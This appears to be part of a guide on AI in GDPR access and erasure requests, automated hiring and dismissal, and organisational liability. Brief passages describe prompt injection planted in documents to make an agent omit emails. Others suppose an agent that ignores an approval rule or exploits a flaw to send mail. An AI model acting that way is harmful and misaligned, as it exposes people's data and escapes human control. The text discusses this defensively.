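Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the comparison was unfair, because only the second process included human reviewers who could reject documents. They compared like with like:

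| | Generative AI tool | Older machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, software alone | 88% | 97% |
| Relevant documents left after the junior lawyers' review | 60% | 64% |

The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so human review removed more relevant material than the AI tool had missed. Only 28.6% of the documents the AI tool selected were relevant, so a reviewer would have to read about seven to find two relevant ones.

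These figures come from one case with only 73 relevant documents in the sample, and the expert was fallible. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant. A privacy team should therefore write down what "about the requester" means before anyone starts sorting, and check a sample of the documents its reviewers reject, as well as those the agent discards.

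### Colleagues' data and exemptions

Suppose the file contains notes of an interview in which a colleague criticised the former employee. The opinion is the former employee's personal data, but it may also identify the colleague. In the UK, the company doesn't have to disclose information about another person unless that person consents or disclosure without consent is reasonable. In the EU, the requester can have a copy of the whole document if that is essential for exercising their rights effectively, but the company must take other people's rights into account, as Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR* explains.

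Osborne Clarke argues that AI can't yet make these judgements. The firm sells human review of access requests, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion, but the closest available test gives the claim some support.

Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, had language models decide whether 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents fell under an American exemption for internal deliberations. In its best set-up, a small model that can run on an organisation's own computers found 80% of the exempt sentences, but only 54% of the sentences it flagged were exempt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well. When a second model criticised the small model's answers and a third settled disagreements, the share of exempt sentences found fell to 46%.

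Both models were inexpensive, and access requests involve different exemptions, such as legal privilege and confidential references. Still, a model with that error rate is useful for pointing an officer to passages but unsuitable for deciding what to withhold. The ICO expects a case-by-case decision, and a company that applies an exemption should document its reasons.

### Why most redacted replies contain a miss

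A redaction tool can have a good score and still leak something in almost every reply. If a reply has n passages to redact and the system finds each with probability p, independently of the others, then:

```
average number missed = n(1 - p)

chance of missing at least one = 1 - p^n
```

With 60 passages, this gives:

| Share of passages found | Missed per reply, on average | Replies with at least one miss |
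|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 95% |
| 98% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 6% |

If a system catches 95% and a reviewer catches 60% of what it misses, the combined rate is 98%, so 70% of replies would still leak something. To reach 99.9%, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of what the system misses.

Redaction errors cluster within replies, because a system that doesn't recognise a colleague's nickname will miss it throughout the file. Fewer replies leak personal data than if the errors were independent, but each of those replies leaks more. One missed mention can also undo the other redactions, because it shows the requester whose name is under the black boxes. When a reviewer finds a miss, they should search the whole reply for the same name.

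Measured performance is mostly below 95%. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of the most sensitive data, such as health, religion and dates of birth, and GPT-4.1 found 74%. Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that relies heavily on fixed patterns, found 7%. The test required the right label as well as the right passage, so these figures somewhat understate how much each system would have blacked out.

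Small specialised models, which a company can run without sending files to a supplier, did no better on text from fields such as law and medicine. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that its own model found 72% of the personal data in legal text and 68% in medical text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 64% to 67%, and only about a quarter of what it flagged was correct.

People also make mistakes when redacting documents. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents, most based on real ones, using a score that penalises both missed and unnecessary redactions. The strongest models averaged 0.71 out of 1. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, those models scored 0.81 and the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77. Individual participants redacted 89% of the passages that nobody should share. They redacted 48% of the passages where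 the answer depended on context, but some redacted nearly all of these and others hardly any.

An access request consists largely of such passages. These tests required the systems to find personal data in general, but a reply to the former employee has to show their own data and hide some of their colleagues'. In "Maria said Tom was always late", the right redaction depends on whether Tom or Maria made the request. Stronger models have come out since these tests, but a company still has to test its system on the company's own past replies.

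Vendors' figures need the same check. Chen (2025), in *AI-Driven Document Redaction in UK Public Authorities*, mentions a product claimed to be 97.1% accurate and objects that such figures usually come from prepared datasets. Even if the product found 97.1% of the passages to redact, it would miss at least one in about 83% of replies with 60 such passages. Chen also cites research in which masking tools missed names associated with Black and Asian people more often, so test files should include a realistic range of names.

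Reviewers also need a rule to check against. Chen sent information requests to 44 UK public authorities. Only one used AI for redaction, and half had no formal redaction policy.

### Hidden instructions and the final check

Prompt injection can reach the agent through any document it reads or through the request itself. A colleague might plant an instruction to leave out a certain email, or a requester might try to obtain more than the law allows. Filters won't catch every attempt, so the agent that reads documents shouldn't have permission to send or delete anything. Ordinary software can also check that every document the search found was released, withheld or discarded. If the search returned 212 documents and the three groups add up to 211, the case goes to a person.

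Before sending the response, the officer should open the final files. Software can extract all the text and search it for every redacted name, since text under a black box can sometimes still be copied. The officer also compares the address with the one used in the identity check. Sending personal information to the wrong person was the most common type of breach reported to the ICO in 2024/25, at just over 18%, according to Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*.

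If the company refuses any part of the request, the letter must give the reasons and tell the requester how to complain to the company and the ICO and how to go to court. An agent can draft the information on complaints and court action from a template, but an officer should write the reasons.

### Erasure

A mistaken erasure can destroy the records of someone who made no request. If an agent matches requests by name alone, it may respond to one J. Patel's request by deleting another's pension history, and the second J. Patel may not find out for years. The agent should match at least two identifiers and show an officer a list of what it will delete. A payslip on that list dated after the requester left the company is a sign that the agent has the wrong person.

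Under article 17 of the GDPR, a person can ask a company to erase their data if, for example, the company no longer needs it, but the company can keep data that it needs for legal claims or that the law requires it to keep. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), based on answers from 764 controllers, found that some applied the exceptions automatically, without examining the case. It recommends involving legal or compliance staff in refusals. If the company needs time to decide, it can restrict the data, which means storing it but not otherwise using it.

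If the former employee asks for access and, a week later, for erasure, the company should answer the access request first. Otherwise, it may delete the records the employee asked to see. In the UK, deleting requested information to prevent its disclosure is a criminal offence. If a lawsuit is likely, the company's lawyers should place a legal hold, an order not to delete records that may be needed in the dispute. The deletion software has to enforce the hold, since an agent may never see the lawyers' email.

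A delay before final deletion gives people time to notice mistakes. The EDPB describes one controller whose software moves the data to a separate system that employees can't access, then permanently deletes the data a month later. But the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay, so a 14-day delay that ends within the one-month response period is easier to defend.

Half of the regulators that responded raised concerns about backups. Changing a backup can damage it, so the EDPB accepts that deleting one person's data from it may not always be advisable. In that case, the company needs a list of completed erasures so it can repeat them whenever it restores a backup. Without the list, the former employee's records would return if the company restored a backup after a ransomware attack. The list should contain as little personal data as possible, such as just a staff number.

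Agents create further copies of personal data in saved notes, conversation histories and search indexes. A note that the former employee "seems likely to sue" is personal data too, so both access and erasure requests cover it. The company can keep each case's notes in a separate store and delete the store when it is no longer needed for the case.

Data inside a model are much harder to deal with. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that directly looking up a particular person's data in a language model is almost impossible. A company could question the model, but would have to warn the requester that the answers may be incomplete or invented. It is far easier not to train models on HR files.

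As with searches, the agent's report of a deletion isn't proof, so a separate program should search again for the staff number and record the result. It should also check that the data have been erased, because some controllers in the EDPB's study had only masked part of the data.

### A plan for 2,000 requests a year

The example company in this section receives 1,700 access requests and 300 erasure requests a year. The case counts and times below are assumptions, which it should replace with its own measurements after three months.

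| Work that people do | Cases a year | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check doubtful messages and changes to deadlines | 2,000 | 3 min | 100 |
| Decide unclear identity cases | 400 | 15 min | 100 |
| Check the search plan and run one extra search | 1,700 | 10 min | 283 |
| Read a sample of discarded documents | 3,600 documents | 2 min | 120 |
| Review small replies | 1,200 | 30 min | 600 |
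| Review medium replies | 400 | 2 h | 800 |
| Review large replies | 100 | 10 h | 1,000 |
| Have a second person check redactions in large replies | 100 | 5 h | 500 |
| Check the final files and send them | 1,700 | 3 min | 85 |
| Check and approve erasures | 300 | 45 min | 225 |
| Decide refusals and answer complaints | 100 | 2 h | 200 |
| Run tests, training and log checks | 12 months | 25 h | 300 |
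| Total | | | 4,313 |

The privacy manager owns the agent and applies four rules:

- If a reply reaches the wrong person or reveals a colleague's health data, the agent stops preparing replies and the incident lead takes over the case.
- If the queue grows too long for the team to meet its deadlines, the manager adds reviewers and doesn't shorten the reviews.
- After a model update, the team tests the new version on past cases before using it on new ones.
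- After restoring a backup, the IT team applies the erasure list before anyone else uses the system.

If each person has 1,500 working hours a year after leave and meetings, the plan needs 2.9 full-time staff. Three people provide about 375 hours a month and the average month takes 359, so a 10% rise in requests would put them behind. The company should train at least one more person who can step in.

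The estimate depends most on the large requests, which are 5% of the total but take 1,500 hours, or 35% of the time. If AI-written letters turned another 100 small requests into large ones, the number of requests would still be 2,000, but the team would need about 1,450 more hours, almost enough work for a fourth full-time person.

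## Supervising hiring, performance management and dismissal

Recruiters with 10,000 applications rarely give each one as much attention as a privacy officer can give each reply before the company sends it. Many employers overestimate how much attention their recruiters give. The main evidence is the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, a March 2026 report on what more than 30 employers told the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026.

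### What the ICO found

Employers used automated tools mostly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or early-career jobs, where CVs reveal little. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the tools scored CVs, written answers and behavioural games. Some predicted personality types from the language, tone and content of candidates' speech in video interviews.

Most of the employers thought these tools only supported their decisions. Typically, the software gave each candidate a "fit" score, using weights the recruiter had chosen. A hiring manager then viewed the scores on a dashboard and picked people for the next stage by hand. The employers regarded this step as the human decision. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence suggesting that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

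In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the rejections of red candidates are solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

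A manager using the same tool can therefore make a human decision about one candidate and rubber-stamp the tool's output for the next. An employer can detect this only from its logs, not from its written procedure. In another of the ICO's case studies, an employer with a traffic-light scoring tool didn't track how often reviewers offered a job to someone with a red score.

The report also cites a survey by Zinc, which sells background checks. Of the 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals surveyed, 37% said they automated rejections entirely, while in the official figures only 1% of data-handling businesses reported automated decision-making. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap is another reason to doubt the lower number.

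The ICO's report covers employers who volunteered, and the ICO did not audit or investigate them. It looked at their processes, not at what happened to candidates, so the report doesn't show how many good applicants the tools rejected. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions, and all of them committed to acting on its recommendations (ICO, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026).

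### Reviewing everyone or applying the safeguards

The ICO lets employers either involve a human meaningfully in each decision about each candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards, including the right to a human review. The law firm DLA Piper expects many employers with large numbers of applicants to choose the safeguards because meaningful human involvement is so demanding.

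Reading 10,000 applications at five minutes each takes about 833 hours. At £48 an hour, that costs £40,000, or £400 for each of the 100 jobs. The employer would need 14 recruiters to finish in ten six-hour days.

The table compares this with two arrangements that take less staff time. Its figures are based on the elusion example, in which the software puts 500 people through and 190 of the other 9,500 deserve an interview. The other assumptions are that reviewers who read every rejection spot 60% of the mistakes and that, if the software rejects people automatically, 3% of everyone rejected will appeal, including only 10% of the 190. Appeals are assumed to take 20 minutes each and to correct 80% of the mistaken rejections that are appealed.

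| | Read all 10,000 | Read the 9,500 proposed rejections | Reject automatically, with an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 833 hours | 792 hours | 42 hours (the top 500) |
| Appeals | None | None | 95 hours |
| Random check of 300 rejections | None | None | 25 hours |
| Total | 833 hours | 792 hours | 162 hours |
| Strong candidates recovered, out of 190 | 114 | 114 | 15 through appeals |

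Reading only the proposed rejections cuts reading time by 5%, because the tool proposes rejecting nearly everyone. It also leaves the choice of the 500 who go through to the software, and the ICO wants a person involved in those decisions too. This makes more sense for a tool that proposes few rejections. If it proposed only 1,000, reading those applications would take 83 hours.

Automatic rejection takes about a fifth of the time of a full review, but it recovers far fewer strong candidates. It would recover as many only if about three-quarters of the wrongly rejected candidates appealed. But if reviewers in the full review override 2% of correct rejections, they send about 186 weak candidates to interview.

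A UK employer can combine the two approaches by giving everyone the safeguards and having recruiters read the 1,500 applications just below the cut-off, which takes another 125 hours. The other 8,000 rejections would still be automated. In the EU, an employer that can't rely on an exception to article 22 has to do the full review.

An employer that chooses automated decisions also needs a suitable legal basis for using candidates' data. Many employers the ICO spoke to relied on consent or a contract, but the ICO thinks neither is likely to be suitable in most recruitment. DLA Piper notes that UK employers can now consider "legitimate interests" instead, as long as no special category data is involved. This basis requires them to weigh their own needs against the candidate's.

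Some of the employers had not completed a data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that the law requires before high-risk processing. The employers' privacy notices often described the tools only in general terms or pointed to a supplier's policy, and candidates who don't know that software made a decision have no reason to ask for a human to review it.

### When an appeal can work

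The ICO's draft recruitment guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, gives the example of a financial firm that receives 20,000 applications for graduate jobs and buys software to remove people who don't meet the minimum criteria. The software is 99.9% accurate, so the firm expects it to reject about 20 suitable people. The ICO accepts this as long as those people can challenge the decision, although the legal rules in the draft predate the UK's change of law.

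The appeal works here because the firm tells applicants that the software rejects only people who don't meet the criteria, so someone who has the required degree and is still rejected can see that something went wrong. A candidate whom a behavioural game has scored as insufficiently "adaptable" can't tell whether the score is a mistake. Appeals are therefore a reasonable safeguard when a decision rests on facts the candidate can check, but a poor one for judgements about personality.

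When few applicants are qualified, a tool can be accurate overall and still reject many of the qualified ones. If only 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants meet the criteria, 20 wrong rejections would exclude 2% of those who qualify. A tool that rejected all 20,000 would still be 95% accurate. An employer should therefore ask the vendor what share of qualified applicants the tool rejects.

The rejection email can make appeals easier by stating the facts the software relied on, such as "four years' experience", and including a link for correcting them. The employer should also count the appeals. If 9,500 people are rejected and nobody appeals, the most likely explanation is that they didn't know they could.

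### Comparing selection rates

Neither reviews nor appeals reliably reveal discrimination, because it may become visible only when someone adds up many choices, as in the 528-person CV-screening experiment. Employers can do this with selection rates:

```
selection rate = people selected / people who applied

ratio = lower selection rate / higher selection rate
```

If a tool puts through 30% of the men who apply and 22% of the women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.73. Under guidelines adopted in 1978, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. UK and EU discrimination law have no fixed threshold, but the calculation is just as useful there. At Jobindex, the ratio for the AI's top recommendations would fall below 0.8, and the ratio for the recruiters' own searches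 would narrowly pass.

The ratio is unreliable when numbers are small. If an employer selects three of ten men and two of nine women, the rates are again 30% and 22%. Selecting one more woman would raise the women's rate to 33%, above the men's. The next table shows how much the result could vary by chance in larger groups.

| Applicants in each group | Men and women selected | Ratio | Plausible range (95% confidence) |
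|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 22 | 0.73 | 0.46 to 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 300 and 220 | 0.73 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 and 2,200 | 0.73 | 0.70 to 0.77 |

With 100 applicants in each group, the data are compatible with no difference. With 1,000, the difference is almost certainly real, though the true ratio could still be above 0.8. A small employer can pool several months of results here too.

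Large employers can make the opposite mistake and treat 0.8 as a pass mark. If a tool selects 30% of 10,000 men and 25% of 10,000 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.83. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, and at the men's rate the tool would have selected another 500 women.

The employer has to calculate the ratio for the whole process as well as for each stage. Three stages that each have a ratio of 0.9 look acceptable separately, but together they give 0.73 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The employer should compare selection rates rather than rejection rates, because rejection rates can hide a large difference. When 5% of men and 3% of women get through, the ratio of selection rates is 0.6, but the rejection rates are almost the same, at 95% and 97%.

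A low ratio doesn't show what caused it. The tool may have learned from biased data. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* gives an example in which all the previous successful hires were men in their mid- to late 40s. One criterion, such as unbroken employment, may also be excluding more women than men. The employer then has to find out whether that criterion predicts how well people do the job, and drop it if it doesn't.

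Checking for bias requires data on sex, ethnicity and other characteristics. Most of the tools the ICO saw asked for this in an optional question at the end of the application, and employers used the answers to monitor bias, not to choose candidates. If many applicants skip the question, the results describe only those who answered. A few employers already reviewed their results for bias regularly, and the ICO suggests considering a monthly review.

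### The Uber rulings

Dismissed workers lose income they already depend on, whereas rejected applicants lose a chance of a job. The leading court rulings on automated dismissal concern drivers for ride-hailing apps, which can end a driver's work by blocking, or "deactivating", their account.

Uber had deactivated four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to look for suspicious patterns, and employees in its risk team then investigated. Two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of this procedure and found that there was meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

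The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, in one of three linked judgments against Uber and its rival Ola. The court found that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act" (Fountain Court, 2023). Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. The decisions about those three drivers were solely automated and broke article 22. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the fourth driver had spoken to Uber in person before losing the account, which made human involvement plausible.

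Uber's procedure would have looked good on paper, with trained staff, written protocols and a second reviewer, but it lacked proof that any of this changed outcomes. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court could not point to any examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team talked to a driver after an initial block and based its decision on that conversation. An employer that uses software to flag staff should therefore record how many flags its managers dismissed, what employees told the managers, and what the managers found out for themselves.

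The linked judgments also covered much more than dismissal. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* reports that assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud could all count as automated decisions. Uber could not use trade secrets to refuse all explanation. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day.

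### A fine for automatic suspensions

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to the CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP found no human involvement when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings.

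Uber is appealing the fine, which covers conduct from 2018 to 2022. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's defence that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021.

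Whatever happens on appeal, employers should not assume that a temporary suspension is minor, because a driver with a blocked account earns nothing that day. An employer that has to suspend someone immediately for safety reasons can limit the harm by paying them during the suspension and having a person review the case within hours.

### Why a flag is weak evidence

Fraud software can be accurate and still flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 workers are cheating. The software flags 90 of them, along with 2% of the 9,900 honest workers, which is 198 people. If a manager confirms every flag, 69% of the 288 workers dismissed will be innocent.

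Performance scores have a similar problem because they rest on limited data. A courier whose long-run average rating would be 4.7 might work for a company that deactivates anyone below 4.6. If individual ratings typically vary by about 0.7 points, the courier has roughly a 22% chance of falling below the line after 30 ratings through bad luck alone. After 300 ratings, the chance is under 1%. The company should set a minimum number of ratings before anyone considers action, and check whether customers rate some groups lower for the same work.

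A manager deciding on dismissal should start from the underlying records, such as trips or customer complaints, rather than from the software's score. The employee should see the same evidence and have a chance to answer it before the decision. For example, someone with a low output figure may have spent the month training a new colleague, which the software didn't count.

### The Platform Work Directive

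EU law goes further than the GDPR for people who work through apps. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It does not include the exceptions for contractual necessity and consent in article 22 of the GDPR.

The directive also requires platforms to have enough people overseeing automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, and to protect these people from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This protection addresses the fear that kept Polish employment staff from overriding their algorithm. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

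Platform workers can ask for an explanation of a decision, even if software only supported the decision, and can request a review. The platform must answer a review request within two weeks, half the time the UK allows for a challenge to an automated decision. It must give written reasons for a suspension or termination by the day it takes effect. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) adds that platforms may not monitor workers' private conversations, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union.

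Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Around ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

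The delay matters because a directive generally can't bind a private company until a country passes its own law. A courier suspended by an app in Milan can rely on the new rules, while one in Berlin still depends mainly on the GDPR. The directive also covers only platform work, so it doesn't apply to a supermarket that uses similar software to manage its warehouse staff. From December 2027 that supermarket will have to follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, unless the exception for older systems covers its software.

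### The United States

No general federal law requires an employer to have a person review an automated hiring or dismissal decision. Federal discrimination law applies to the results of these decisions, whether a person or software made them, and in *Mobley v. Workday* a court is considering how far that law applies to vendors of screening software. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone, but workers can still sue, and several states and cities have their own rules.

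One of California's two sets of regulations covers employment. It took effect on 1 October 2025 and confirms that using an automated system can break discrimination law if the system harms people because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. A puzzle game that draws out information about a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry. Employers must keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The employment regulations don't expressly require human review.

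The state's privacy regulations are closer to the European approach. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion, suspension or termination. Employers already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply (Akin Gump, *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The rules generally cover only medium-sized and large for-profit employers (Littler, *California’s Long-Awaited Final Regulations*). These employers must assess the risks, notify people beforehand and give them access to information about the decision.

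An employer can avoid these duties by having a person make the decision, but according to National Law Review, that person must be able to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The manager who glances at red candidates would fail the second requirement.

People can also opt out of automated decisions, with some exceptions. An employer need not offer an opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* describes another exception, for hiring and work assignments, which applies if the technology doesn't discriminate unlawfully. That exception doesn't cover dismissal, so an employer that automates dismissals should set up the human appeal.

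Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and has required them to tell people when they use AI for such decisions. The law doesn't require human review. Under an older Illinois law on video interviews, an employer that relies solely on AI analysis to choose who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it selects and those it doesn't.

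Colorado is harder to plan for because legislators postponed the start of its 2024 law on high-risk AI from February to June 2026 and then worked on a narrower replacement. The 2024 version let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible, and required employers to keep impact assessments for three years. An employer that hires there should check which text and start date now apply before designing its process.

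New York City, by contrast, requires audits of automated tools that screen job candidates, but doesn't require a human to review anyone's application. An independent auditor must calculate the tool's selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity no more than a year before the employer uses it. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

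| | Human review | Records and notices |
|---|---|---|
| California, employment rules | Not expressly required | Automated-decision data for at least four years |
| California, privacy rules | Takes a decision outside the rules if meaningful; an appeal to a human can replace the opt-out | Risk assessment, advance notice, access on request |
| Illinois | Not required | Notice that the employer uses AI |
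| New York City | Not required | Yearly independent audit, published summary, advance notice |

The city's law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. They have the same incentive as the employers in the ICO's report to describe a tool as decision support. Enforcement has been weak. A state comptroller's audit published in December 2025 reviewed 32 companies that the city's enforcement department had already checked. The department had found one violation, and the comptroller's auditors found 17 possible ones. The department relied mainly on complaints, but candidates who don't know that an employer used a tool can hardly complain that it wasn't audited.

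## Who stays accountable when tasks are delegated to AI

Suppose the company's reply to the former employee includes a colleague's medical note. The agent attached the wrong file, the privacy officer approved the reply without opening it, and the supplier had replaced the model a week earlier. When the colleague asks who is accountable, they could mean who did the task, who must answer for it to a regulator or a court, who can explain what happened, or who pays for the harm. An organisation can delegate only some of these responsibilities.

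| | To an AI system | To an employee | To a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answering for it | No | Usually only to the employer | Only for the supplier's own legal duties |
| Explaining it | No, though it produces records | Yes, with access to the log | Yes, if the contract requires it |
| Paying for harm | No | Rarely | In part |

### Why the organisation answers for its AI

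Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the controller to comply and to be able to demonstrate it. Article 24 requires the controller to take suitable measures and keep them up to date, and article 82 entitles people to compensation for damage that an infringement causes. A controller has to be a person, a company, a public authority or a similar body. An AI system is none of these, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay compensation.

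In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a special legal status for the most advanced robots, but by 2020 it had concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality. Such a status would do little for a colleague harmed by an AI system. The system could pay compensation only from money that someone had set aside for it, so whoever provided the money would decide how much victims could recover.

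In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for inaccurate information from its chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the discount after travelling, which was wrong, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

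The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than personal data. But an employer whose recruitment chatbot gives applicants the wrong deadline should expect the same result. The UK regulator, the ICO, takes a similar view. Legal 500 quotes its director of technology regulation as saying that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."

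### Why blaming an employee fails

The company might instead blame the privacy officer who approved the reply. The leading EU judgment on that defence is the Court of Justice's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024, C-741/21). GP, a German lawyer, used a legal database run by juris. In November 2018 he told juris to stop using his data for marketing, apart from some newsletters. It sent him two advertising leaflets in January 2019 and, after he complained in April, another in May. When he sued for compensation, juris argued that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee had failed to follow instructions.

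The Court held that a controller can't escape liability by proving that it gave an instruction and an employee disobeyed it, because the controller must make sure that its employees apply its instructions correctly. If it could escape liability this way, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect. The law presumes that the controller is at fault, so to avoid paying, it has to prove that no breach of its own data-protection duties caused the damage.

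GP still had to prove that he had suffered damage, however slight, because an infringement alone doesn't entitle a person to compensation. Compensation covers only the harm actually suffered and doesn't rise with the seriousness or number of the infringements. Fines, which are meant to punish, follow a different rule. According to IAPP's *The CJEU rules on the liability of controllers*, a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement, but its management need not have known about it.

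The company therefore can't use the privacy officer's mistake as a defence against the colleague's claim. UK courts don't have to follow the judgment, but the UK's version of article 82 contains the same exemption, which applies only if the controller proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

### When an agent departs from its instructions

The *juris* judgment is about people acting under a controller's authority, and an AI agent isn't a person. That difference is unlikely to help the company, because article 82(3) exempts it only if it proves that it wasn't responsible, whether a person or an agent carried out the task.

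An AI agent instructed to "never send a reply without approval" may still send one if its account has permission to send email. The company could have removed that permission, so it is in a weaker position than if an employee had disobeyed the same instruction. Telling an employee not to do something is often the only practical control, whereas software can make the action impossible for an agent.

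The case is harder if the company removed the permission and tested the agent thoroughly, but the agent still reached the mail server through an unknown flaw. The company could argue that it had met all its duties, so no breach of duty caused the damage. It would need its test results, access records and logs to prove this, and how much testing is enough remains unsettled. If the argument succeeded, the colleague might get nothing from the company.

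Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) suggests that an employer might also avoid liability when an employee acts outside their duties and on their own account. The Court didn't need to decide this in *juris*. In a British example from 2014, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, angry about a disciplinary warning, published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta.

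Unlike an employee, an AI agent can't act on its "own account", because it has no private life or legal interests outside the work, though it may pursue a goal that nobody intended. An outsider who hijacks the agent with hidden instructions can act on their own account. But the EU's Court of Justice has held, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that an attack by a third party doesn't by itself release a controller from liability. The company would have to show that poor security played no part.

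### Along the supply chain

The redaction supplier, which is the employer's processor, often uses a model developed by a third company. That company may process the files on the supplier's behalf, and it is usually a controller for the personal data it used to train the model.

A supplier acting as a processor has to compensate people only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the lawful instructions of the controller, here the employer. If both are responsible for the same damage, the person harmed can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

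Contracts often limit what an employer can recover from a supplier. If claims cost the employer £50,000 and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees (£12,000), the employer bears at least £38,000, even if the supplier caused the whole problem. The cap doesn't affect the colleague, who never signed the contract.

A controller can also be fined for what its processor does. The EU Court of Justice decided this in case C-683/21, about a Lithuanian health authority and the developer of a Covid app. Exceptions include cases where the processor uses the data for its own purposes or in a way the controller can't reasonably have agreed to. An employer that wants to rely on an exception needs to have written down what it agreed to.

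The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It will help people sue developers over injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but it doesn't cover the lost chance of a job.

### Who controls an agent's settings

Agents make it harder to tell a controller from a processor. Accountability is one of six themes in the ICO's October 2026 call for evidence. According to Legal 500, the ICO found that some developers accept being controllers only for initial development, maintenance and security, and say that other companies are controllers for everything later. The ICO answered that organisations should interpret "controller" broadly. Whoever decides on protocols, permissions and access controls may be deciding the means of processing, and so may become a controller.

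European regulators already let a processor choose technical details, such as which program to use, but expect the controller to decide essential matters, such as which data to use and who has access. An agent's permission setting can determine both at once.

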